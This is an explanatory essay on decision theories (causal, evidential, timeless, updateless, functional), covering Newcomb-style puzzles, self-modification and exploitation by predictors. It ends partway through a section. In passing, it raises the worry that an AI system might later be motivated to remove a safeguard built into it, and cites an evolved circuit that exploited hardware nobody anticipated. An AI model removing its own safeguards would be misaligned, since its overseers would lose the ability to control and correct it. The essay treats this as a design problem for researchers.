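# Should an AI's decision theory be fixed or adapted to its environment?

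## Decision procedures and agents that predict them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. A *decision procedure* is a rule or program that turns those beliefs and aims into a choice. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities the agent should use when it supposes that it performs an act it may never perform. Any sensible answer works for everyday choices, but the answers can recommend different acts when someone has forecast the agent's choice and already acted on the forecast.

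The usual name for such a forecaster is a *predictor*, or Omega. It can be far less capable than the superintelligence from another galaxy that writers on the subject tend to picture. A predictor may run a copy of the agent's program or reason about the program without running it, and it may sometimes be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of an artificial agent whose programmers know its inner workings well enough to forecast with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Other things equal, an agent that always follows one known procedure is easier to forecast than one that keeps revising its procedure. Being easier to forecast can help or harm the agent, depending on who is forecasting and why.

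### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left B empty. The predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what B contains.

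Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's work of the 1960s, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news in expectation. It therefore uses probabilities conditional on the act. Learning that it had taken only B would make the agent 99% sure that B was full; learning that it had taken both would make it 99% sure that B was empty. The sums are:

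- B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes only B. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, as long as the probability of a correct forecast was above 50.05%.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981) developed *causal decision theory* (CDT), under which an agent should choose the act that causes the best results in expectation. Soares and Fallenstein describe one way to make this precise, using Judea Pearl's causal diagrams. The agent represents its situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, removes every arrow that leads into its act, sets the act by hand, and follows the remaining arrows forward. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the contents of B, so the agent must use the same probability p that B is full for both acts. One-boxing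 is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see whether it holds a million dollars or nothing. Either way, she can see that the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than B alone, and if the agent could ask her which choice would leave it richer, she would answer "both". This is the most intuitive form of the causal theorist's argument, and it is hard to find a false step in it. Yet over many runs, CDT agents would leave with $11,000 each on average, and EDT agents with $990,000.

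Causal theorists accept the figures but answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, much as an eccentric might pay a million dollars to anyone who believes that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays only according to its forecast of the choice, so any agent who predictably takes one box gets the money, whatever procedure it used to decide. The two sides disagree about what would be a fair test of a decision procedure.

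### One computation in two places

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms (1980), counts against EDT, whereas Newcomb's problem alone might lead one to conclude that EDT is right. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, since smoking cannot affect its health. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, so it gives up $1,000 without improving its health. Some defenders of EDT answer that a self-aware agent would already have noticed its craving and taken it as evidence of the lesion, so it might as well smoke. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT with this repair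 also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed *timeless decision theory* (TDT) as a single rule under which an agent both one-boxes and smokes. A TDT agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation is run. Yudkowsky published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in August 2009 and the full account in 2010.

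The summary gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows how both machines start out, but hasn't done the multiplication, is unsure what either will display. If she then learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she concludes that the Venus calculator does too, although no signal has passed between them. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this link, because she already knew everything about the physical causes and lacked only a fact of arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the unknown result of the computation, with arrows running from it to every device that performs the computation.

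The agent then treats its own decision in the same way. It draws a graph in which one node stands for the output of its decision computation, and takes the known starting state of that computation as given. It sets the node to each possible output in turn and follows the arrows forward, as a causal theorist would. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs to the agent's hand and another to the predictor's model of the agent, so setting the node to "B alone" changes both. The expected values are $990,000 for taking B alone and $11,000 for taking both boxes, the same as under EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from the node to the lesion, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision. Setting the node therefore leaves the probability of cancer unchanged, and the agent smokes.

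The same reasoning applies in a variant without a predictor. An agent and its exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT agents reason that defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so both defect and get $1,000. TDT agents reason that the two choices are the output of one computation, so the mixed outcomes cannot happen, and both cooperate and get $1,000,000. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma and Newcomb's problem share a structure. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection by noting that a good predictor has something like the agent's twin inside its own mind.

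Yudkowsky acknowledged in the summary that he could not yet say in general how to draw the graph when one computation only resembles another, or when a predictor reasons about a program without simulating it. TDT agents also do badly on some problems. One of the open problems led other people to a different kind of theory, in which the agent chooses a policy rather than a single act.

### Counterfactual mugging

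In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this theory first appeared. Omega tosses a fair coin and, on one result, asks the agent for $100. On the other result, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 when asked. The puzzle also works with a reward of $1,000, though the margin is narrower. Suppose that Omega asks on heads and pays on tails, is honest, and predicts perfectly.

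| The agent's plan | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450. After the coin comes down heads, Omega asks for the $100. There will be no second round, so paying costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing.

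Nesov adds the condition that the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed. The agent therefore could not have signed a contract with a third party beforehand to forfeit a larger sum if it failed to pay, so whether it pays depends on how it reasons at that moment. A CDT agent refuses because paying would cause only a loss. An EDT agent also refuses because it already knows that the coin shows heads, and given that knowledge, paying would be evidence only that it was $100 poorer. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists the answer under TDT as undefined.

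The puzzle separates two ways of using information. An *updateful* agent judges each act by the probabilities it holds after its observations. Once it has seen heads, tails has probability zero, so the $1,000 no longer counts in favor of paying. An *updateless* agent chooses among *policies*, which are full plans for what to do after each possible observation. It rates them by its *prior*, the probabilities it held before the observations in question, and follows the best one. Heads and tails are equally likely under the prior, so the best policy includes paying on heads, and the updateless agent pays.

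The conflict remains even if Omega's forecasts are imperfect. If Omega is right with probability q about both payers and refusers, a policy of paying is worth 500q − 50 dollars. A policy of refusing is worth 500 − 500q dollars, because Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is therefore the better policy whenever q is above 55%.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai turned this way of choosing into a theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), though the name *updateless decision theory* (UDT) came later. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S, which receives everything it remembers and perceives as input X and must return an output Y. The world is itself something like a program that contains S, perhaps in several places. S is unsure which world-program is real, so it has a list of candidates, with a probability for each and a measure of how good each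 way they could run would be. For every possible Y, S estimates how the candidates would run if it returned Y on input X, and it then returns the Y with the highest expected value.

S does not discard world-programs that conflict with what it has seen. A world-program can affect the comparison only if it gives S the input X or otherwise depends on what S would do with X, because any other world-program runs the same way for every Y. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program with one branch for each side of the coin. The heads branch runs S on the input "heads" and takes away $100 if S pays. The tails branch contains Omega's prediction of what S returns on that same input. S's answer to "heads" therefore affects both branches, which are weighted equally, and paying has the higher expected value.

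Dai first had the program choose an output for the one input it had received. A follow-up of February 2010, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, made the whole policy the object of choice, and UDT has usually meant this ever since. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, give the rule in compact form. Choose the policy σ that maximises

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is the value of an outcome, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent follows σ.

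An updateless agent reacts to evidence whenever its prior favours a policy of doing so, although the word "updateless" misleads many readers into thinking that it ignores evidence. In Dai's second example, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, the program must state the probability that the next ball is red, and its score rewards accuracy. The best policy, judged from the start, is to give the share of red balls among those that remain, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. An ordinary Bayesian, who revises her probabilities after each draw, would give the same answers. The two differ only where somebody's treatment of the agent in one branch depends on what it would do in another.

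An updateless agent's choice depends on its prior, and a story about Omega does not always supply one. Demski (2024) observes in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that in Newcomb's problem the prior can be read off the description. In counterfactual mugging the description includes the fact that the coin has landed, so the reader has to reconstruct a state in which both sides were still possible. It is unclear what else was possible in that state. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives money to people who would have refused Omega. Another worked out a case in which the agent must settle its policy before knowing which of them it will meet. If No-mega also pays $1,000 and turns up with probability p, the policy of paying Omega is worth 450(1 − p) dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 1,000p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. Two agents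 that follow the same updateless procedure may therefore act in opposite ways because they started from different priors.

A more basic objection is that the agent who pays is not the one who profits. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems in which updateless reasoning raises the expected value for the agent choosing, in its actual situation, from problems like counterfactual mugging, where the gain goes to other possible selves that the chooser no longer believes are real. Defenders of paying argue that an agent that wants, before the toss, to be the kind that pays must actually pay when heads comes up. For an updateful agent, this shows at most that it would have been good to be bound to pay, but it isn't bound and would lose $100 by paying. The two sides disagree about whether a possibility the agent has ruled out should still count in its choice, not about the arithmetic.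 The $450 cannot settle this because it is an average over both outcomes of the toss.

The same conflict arises in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it predicts that the agent, on seeing B full, would take only B. Updateful agents of either school who see the million take both boxes, since they can see that both together hold $1,001,000. But with a 99% accurate predictor, these agents find B full only 1% of the time, and they average $11,000. An agent with the policy of taking only B when it is full, and both boxes when B is empty, averages $990,010, even though it gives up a visible $1,000 whenever B is full.

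Yudkowsky and Soares formulated the idea behind TDT and UDT academically in 2017 as *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between two physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence". An FDT agent treats its choice as determining everything that depends on its function in this way, including a forecast made yesterday.

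### What being predictable brings

One-boxers get their million because the predictor can tell what they will do. Omega, likewise, can pay the agent who would have paid on heads only because it can predict what that agent would do. An updateless agent can earn these sums without contracts or other commitment devices. This is part of the case for self-endorsement, the property that an agent running a procedure would not replace it if given the option. But people with worse intentions can also read an agent's program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who obtains the code of a wealthy trading agent and will make a ruinous threat only if he is sure that the agent would give in. He can be sure if the agent follows CDT, because once he has made the threat, paying costs the agent less than refusing. A different procedure might have given him no reason to make the threat, but it might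 also have exposed the agent to somebody else. Should an agent then keep to one procedure so that others can rely on what it will do, or should it stay free to change its procedure when it learns who has been studying it?

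## What it means to fix a decision procedure, and the case for doing so

An agent's decision theory can be fixed in four senses. The agent may always perform the same act, follow the same policy, judge policies by the same prior, or choose policies by the same procedure. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a variant of counterfactual mugging that distinguishes the four. The coin is weighted, and the agent at first considers every degree of weighting equally likely. Omega lets it watch some demonstration tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads after the same demonstrations, and gives it $100 if so.

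Suppose h of ten demonstrations were heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is then (h + 1)/12, and planning to pay is worthwhile if that chance is below 10/11.

| Heads in ten demonstrations | Chance of heads next | Average value of planning to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/12 | +$45.00 |
| 9 | 10/12 | +$8.33 |
| 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 |

The best policy is therefore to pay unless all ten demonstrations came up heads. An agent with this policy acts differently on different evidence, though the policy stays the same. The agent found the policy by applying a procedure (choose the policy with the highest expected value) to a prior (all weightings equally likely). If it had started nearly sure that the coin favoured heads, the same procedure would have led it to a different policy.

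Fixing the procedure alone would settle very little, so the case for a fixed procedure is a case for fixing the procedure and the prior together, while acts remain free to vary. Demski and colleagues also consider an Omega that pools the evidence. On tails, it pays with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying across all the demonstrations it might have seen. Suppose the agent sees ten heads, which had a prior chance of 1/11. By the prior, planning to pay in that case adds 1/2 × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55 to the expected reward and costs $10 × 1/12 = $0.83, since the prior chance of eleven heads in a row was 1/12. An agent that keeps its prior therefore pays. If it instead adopted its current probabilities as a new prior and ran the same procedure again, it would expect paying to gain it $0.76 and lose it $9.17, so it would refuse.

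### How an updateless agent learns

Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, wrote of updateless agents as if they were sometimes scared of information. Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise the idea in that description. In his view, learning is just reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that branch of possibilities, so an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant unless someone else punishes it specifically for having learned something. Soto agreed and said he had perhaps caricatured the view for lay readers. He was concerned that an agent whose action depends on a piece of information can respond well in some situations but gives others a way to exploit it elsewhere. The agent has to use its prior to decide which information its actions should depend on.

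MacAskill (2019) made a blunter objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill argued that an agent that maximises expected utility by its prior would still choose avocado. Demski replied in the comments that this overlooks most of the available policies. Suppose the prior gave avocado a 70% chance of being the favourite, and the favourite is worth 1 and the other sandwich 0. By the prior, always choosing avocado is worth 0.7, always choosing hummus is worth 0.3, and choosing whichever turns out to taste better is worth 1. An updateless agent therefore follows the last policy and eats the hummus.

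Demski and colleagues specify when an updateless agent will behave exactly like an updateful one. Its choice after an observation must have a negligible effect on how well things go in the branches where it observes something else, and on how probable each branch is. Choosing a sandwich meets this condition, but paying Omega doesn't.

### The argument for settling the procedure once

If policies can already contain so much learning, it is hard to see what an agent would gain by revising the procedure that picks them. The argument can be set out in four steps:

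1. The right measure of a policy is its expected value by the prior.
2. The agent chooses among all policies, including those under which it changes its conduct, adopts another method of choosing, or rewrites its program after certain observations.
3. For any revision of the procedure that someone might propose, there is a policy that produces the same behaviour.
4. So if a revision looks worthwhile by the prior, the best policy already includes it, and if it doesn't look worthwhile, the agent has no reason to make it.

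Demski and colleagues prove a version of this. For a policy that includes self-modifications, they work out an "effective" policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modifying. They assume that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected value. A self-modifying policy is therefore never better than its effective policy, so an agent that chooses whole policies never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. It might still do so to break a tie between equally good policies.

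The assumption about equal value could fail. If a powerful being paid agents for having rewritten themselves, or fined those written in C++, two agents that behaved identically would earn different amounts. Demski and colleagues exclude such worlds as unfair.

The argument also depends on a good prior. In the game where Omega pools the evidence, suppose the agent's prior puts the average chance of tails at 20%, but this coin lands tails only 1% of the time. By the prior, a policy of always paying is worth 0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $10 = $12, but the agent actually loses $8.90 on average. No run of demonstrations will change its behavior, because its prior implies that the best policy is to pay regardless of what the demonstrations show. An updateful agent with the same poor prior would notice all the heads and stop paying. And if the agent never considered some possibility, it did not account for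 that possibility when choosing its policy.

Finally, the agent must be able to carry out the search. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 orders, and if the agent may pay or refuse after each, there are 2^1024 policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. This example has an easy shortcut, but harder problems may not. Demski and colleagues also point to agents that are unsure of mathematical facts because they haven't had time to work them out. In *logical induction*, the best-developed account of such agents, the agent assigns probabilities to unproved claims and improves them as it reasons. The early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent that held itself to what it would have wanted at that stage would be following a more or less arbitrary judgment. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated on its later reasoning whenever that is advantageous, but they do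 not yet know how to achieve this.

The argument is therefore strongest for an ideal agent. If an agent started with a prior chosen with little thought, the fourth step shows only that revision looks pointless when judged by that prior, which the agent has good reason to distrust.

### Self-endorsement

Agents that don't choose whole policies may still have reason to adopt a procedure of this kind. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent that can edit its own program and learns that it will soon face Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor who has not yet examined it. Adding an exception that makes it take only box B would cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in B, whereas leaving its program alone would get it only $1,000. The agent therefore rewrites itself for purely causal reasons, so CDT lacks self-endorsement, which Yudkowsky calls "reflective consistency".

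EDT lacks it too, as Yudkowsky shows with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda causes an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and subjects who drink it will later receive $1,000,000. The other causes a craving for vanilla and carries no prize. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000, and 90% of the people who choose each flavour drank the matching soda. When an EDT agent chooses, it compares an expected $900,000 for chocolate with $101,000 for vanilla, and eats chocolate. Before drinking, it would rather commit to vanilla, because a choice made that early is no evidence about which soda it will get, so vanilla has an expected value of $501,000 and chocolate $500,000.

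Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria to describe what a CDT agent would turn into. In problems where payoffs depend only on the choices an agent makes or would make, Gloria works out which type of chooser does best and chooses as that type would. A CDT agent that expects such problems, but doesn't know which ones, would resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. Yudkowsky intends TDT as a general theory that yields Gloria's choices. In his 2010 paper, he claims that a CDT or EDT agent, given the option, would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. He notes that nobody has a formal way to calculate the expected utility of whole procedures, so the claim rests on particular cases.

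However, the CDT agent would not become a full TDT agent. *Son of CDT*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes the successor it would write. Suppose one predictor examines the agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and another predictor examines it on Wednesday. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can affect Monday's forecast, so it would conclude that its successor should take both boxes from Monday's predictor and only box B from Wednesday's. A TDT agent would take only box B from both, and would do far better in Monday's game. The successor's choices would therefore always depend on the date of the rewrite.

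Self-endorsement is also weaker evidence of a good procedure than it may seem. Yudkowsky jokes that an agent which always takes the first option in alphabetical order would never replace its procedure, because no decision theory comes before "alphabetical". An agent that valued causal reasoning for its own sake, more than any sum of money, would also keep its procedure. And a sensible agent may want to rewrite itself because someone has threatened it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a superintelligence will kill a parent's child unless the parent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order without thinking about the consequences. A parent who could edit her own mind would do so, but that wouldn't mean she had reasoned badly before.

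### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers and economists have long studied agents whose later selves will not want to carry out their earlier plans. They distinguish three ways of handling this conflict, and counterfactual mugging shows how the three differ. Suppose an updateful agent hears, before the toss, about the version in which Omega asks for $100 on heads and pays $1,000 on tails.

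A *naive* chooser plans to pay because the plan is worth $450, but when the coin comes down heads, it reconsiders and refuses. Omega foresaw this, so the naive chooser gets nothing on tails either. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own refusal and plans around it. It will spend up to $450 on a device that forces it to pay, and if no such device is for sale, it accepts that it will get nothing. Ulysses was a sophisticated chooser when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser makes the plan and carries it out because it made the plan, so it collects the $450 without buying anything. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose 1985 work Yudkowsky discusses, argued that resolute choosers do better because they save the cost of binding themselves.

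A sophisticated chooser makes only plans that it expects to keep, so it never abandons one and is consistent over time in the usual sense. But it would rewrite itself before the toss if it could, so it still lacks self-endorsement.

Resolute choosers have a different weakness, because they need a plan to stick to. In Nesov's original puzzle, the agent hears of the game only after the toss, so a resolute CDT agent that has never considered such games has no resolution to keep and refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays whether or not it has considered such games before. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Gloria, who needs no advance warning to one-box. A resolute agent could mostly overcome this weakness by resolving now to act, in every future problem, as it would have wished to bind itself to act. Its behavior would then be hard to distinguish from an updateless agent's.

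McClennen also described a game in which a private resolution isn't enough. Row must decide whether to trust Column, and Column then decides whether to take advantage. Column does better by taking advantage whatever Row does, so Row plays safe and each gets 2. If Column could bind itself not to take advantage by giving up 0.2, Row would trust it, and Row would get 4 and Column 2.8. But if Column made the resolution silently, Row would still play safe and Column would get only 1. A fixed procedure brings this sort of gain only when others can tell that the agent has it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem can tell, but in ordinary life other people often can't.

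### Trust between an agent and its successor

Demski and colleagues treat self-endorsement as a kind of trust. In their sense, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, and trust is always relative to some set of possible modifications. Their interest is partly practical, because a safeguard built into an AI system is of little use if the system will later have a motive to remove it.

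They are not satisfied with their theorem about agents that choose whole policies. Such an agent settles everything in one calculation, so its earlier self never has to rely on a later self whose choices it can't foresee. A more realistic result would allow for new thinking at each step and show that the earlier self can trust the later one without knowing what it will do.

They therefore turn to Dai's original version of UDT, in which the agent picks only its response to the current observation. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the first choice, and tells it which round it is in. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it will press red in the other round with probability r, the expected payoff in dollars is 5r for red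 and 10(1 − r) for green, so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that chose both responses together would press green twice. An agent that failed to coordinate in this way would have a reason to rewrite itself to choose whole policies.

Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assumption and show that the agent then has no reason to modify itself, but they concede that this result follows almost entirely from the assumption. Their best theorem doesn't require the agent to know its later choices, only the rule by which it will make them. It holds only for self-modifications that change a single response and do not trigger further self-modifications. It also requires the agent to value an unknown future choice, made by its own rule, at least as highly as the best choice it could name today. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you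 know what the move is. They present all these results as sketches and say that the theory is a long way from giving practical advice.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing an agent, and revising it when it goes wrong, is not enough to give high confidence in it. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to produce a circuit that oscillates. In a simulation it would have done so, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. An observer who checked only the output would have seen the desired oscillation without learning that it depended on those computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers of very capable systems need a theoretical account of why a procedure will choose well in situations nobody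 has anticipated.

This is a good reason to want a procedure that people understand, and to object to an agent that changes its procedure in ways nobody has analysed. It isn't an objection to revision itself, since designers could also analyse the rule by which the agent revises its procedure. The circuit also shows that theorists can learn little about a physical device from a theorem about an ideal procedure unless somebody can show that the device carries out that procedure.

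### Can a good disposition lead to an irrational act?

Many philosophers accept that being a certain type of agent can be beneficial, but deny that this makes the resulting acts rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why, as a journal referee, he did not recommend Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for publication. He imagines someone who has done something ruinous, which a blackmailer will reveal unless paid $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the situation will never recur. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because agents that refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz considers this insane, because the threat has already arrived and the agent can no longer avoid it.

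Yudkowsky quotes a similar reply from James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000 in a Newcomb problem, and Irene, who refuses it and ends up rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were like Irene. Joyce says that she envies the options Irene had, and that she can do so while still thinking that taking the $1,000 is right for anyone who faces the choice. Yudkowsky answers that, unlike someone who wishes for better genes, Rachel is wishing only that she had made a different choice. He describes her wish fairly, but this doesn't refute Joyce, who accepts the wish and denies that it gives her any reason to refuse the $1,000 once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

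MacAskill explains the disagreement by distinguishing a standard for judging acts from a method for making decisions. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb, such as valuing rooks above bishops. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which method works best for an agent. He proposes judging everything separately by its causal effects. The right act is the one that causes the best results, and the same goes for the right character or rule. On this view, an agent may have good reason to become someone who refuses blackmail, even though each refusal is irrational.

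Despite this objection, Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life should consider how others will treat it because of its dispositions. But he and MacAskill deny that the engineer would always choose FDT. MacAskill thinks the best method to program would be messy and would depend on the facts of the world and the agent's computing power. If he is right, an engineer who is unsure of those facts has some reason to let the agent adjust its method as it learns them. MacAskill's proposal also has the same limitation as the CDT agent's successor. A disposition cannot cause a forecast made before the disposition existed, so causal reasoning gives no reason to acquire it for the sake of that forecast.

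Schwarz suggests that an engineer could get many of the benefits by changing what the agent wants. An agent with a strong sense of pride, which would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit, refuses to pay even under CDT. He also considers twins in separate cells, who each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If each cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent reduces the total from ten years to two when the twin is silent, and makes no difference when she confesses. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours. But the engineer has to give the agent aims it would not otherwise have had, and must choose them well.

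He adds that FDT agents consider more than the effects of their own dispositions. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers even a miserable existence to none. So by FDT he should have children, which leaves him worse off than a CDT agent in his place.

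### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection, a case he calls Bomb, makes the harm from keeping to a policy as great as possible. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but the agent must pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She also left a note saying that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, is happy, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

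CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live, while an FDT agent takes Left and dies. To see why, suppose that the simulated agent also sees a bomb and that the real agent values its life at $10 million.

| Plan on seeing a bomb in Left | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Average cost by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, costs nothing | Bomb, agent dies | $10⁻¹⁷ |
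| Take Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, takes Left for nothing | Just under $100 |

Under the prior, taking Left is far better, and it would remain so until the agent valued its life at about $10²⁶ or the predictor's error rate rose to about one in 100,000. Once the agent has seen the bomb, the choice is between paying $100 and certain death.

MacAskill argues that any plausible decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. An FDT agent facing the bomb has this certainty and still takes the worse option.

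Demski replied in the comments that a decision problem should specify how agents would come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they fare across that whole process. At the stated error rate, about one in a trillion trillion agents disposed to take Left would meet the bomb, and the rest would save $100 each. A defender of FDT can therefore compare the agent who burns to a gambler who has lost an excellent bet. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases its defence on subjunctive dependence, the link between two systems that compute the same function. On this view, the agent cannot treat the forecast as settled while treating its own choice as open.

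The comparison with a bet is incomplete, because a gambler who has lost has nothing more to decide, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right. Its earlier plan determines what it should do now only if it ought to keep to the plan, which MacAskill disputes. Both sides can agree about what to program beforehand. Even a CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the simulation would choose the disposition to take Left, because having it would almost certainly prevent the bomb from being there.

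The policy the agent should program also depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill's description leaves open. Another commenter pointed out that the simulation might have shown an empty left box. In that case, the best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. The simulated agent takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves that box empty and the real agent pays nothing. If the predictor makes its one error in a trillion trillion, the agent sees the bomb, takes Right, pays $100 and lives. An updateless agent that sees the bomb would therefore take Right, as a CDT agent would. So even an agent with a fixed decision procedure may need to know how a predictor simulates it to work out what to do.

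## How an adversary can exploit a procedure it can simulate

An agent whose program others can run may earn less than an agent with another program would have earned in its place, accept a loss when it was free to walk away, or hand over money because someone has lied to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, explain why earning less is the least worrying of these harms. For any decision theory, someone can invent a problem that simply pays more to followers of another theory, so no theory can always earn the most. But if an agent accepts losses it could have avoided, whoever collects the money has a reason to seek the agent out.

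### Earning less than another agent would

In 2012 a contributor to LessWrong published two problems on which TDT agents do worse than CDT agents. In Problem 1, Omega sets out the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, but it has simulated a TDT agent facing the same offer instead of predicting what the visitor will do. Box A always holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only B, and nothing if it took both. Omega, which is always truthful, explains this to each visitor but doesn't reveal what the simulated agent did.

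A TDT agent reasons as it would in Newcomb's problem. Its choice and the simulated agent's choice are outputs of the same computation, so they must match. It gets $1,000,000 if both agents take only box B and $1,000 if both take A and B, so it takes only B. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change their contents. Box B is full because the simulated TDT agent took only B, so the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can do equally well by working out what the simulated agent must have done. Its own choice is then no further evidence about what is in box B, so it can take both boxes.

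The difference is only $1,000, but Omega can increase it by putting more money in A. A TDT agent still leaves A behind as long as A holds less than $1,000,000.

| Money in box A | TDT agent gets | CDT agent gets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| $999,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,000 | $999,000 |

In the last row, the CDT agent gets almost twice as much as the TDT agent. The TDT agent may know this, but it can't get the same result by copying the CDT agent's choice. If it took both boxes, the simulated agent would have done so too, and the TDT agent would get $999,000.

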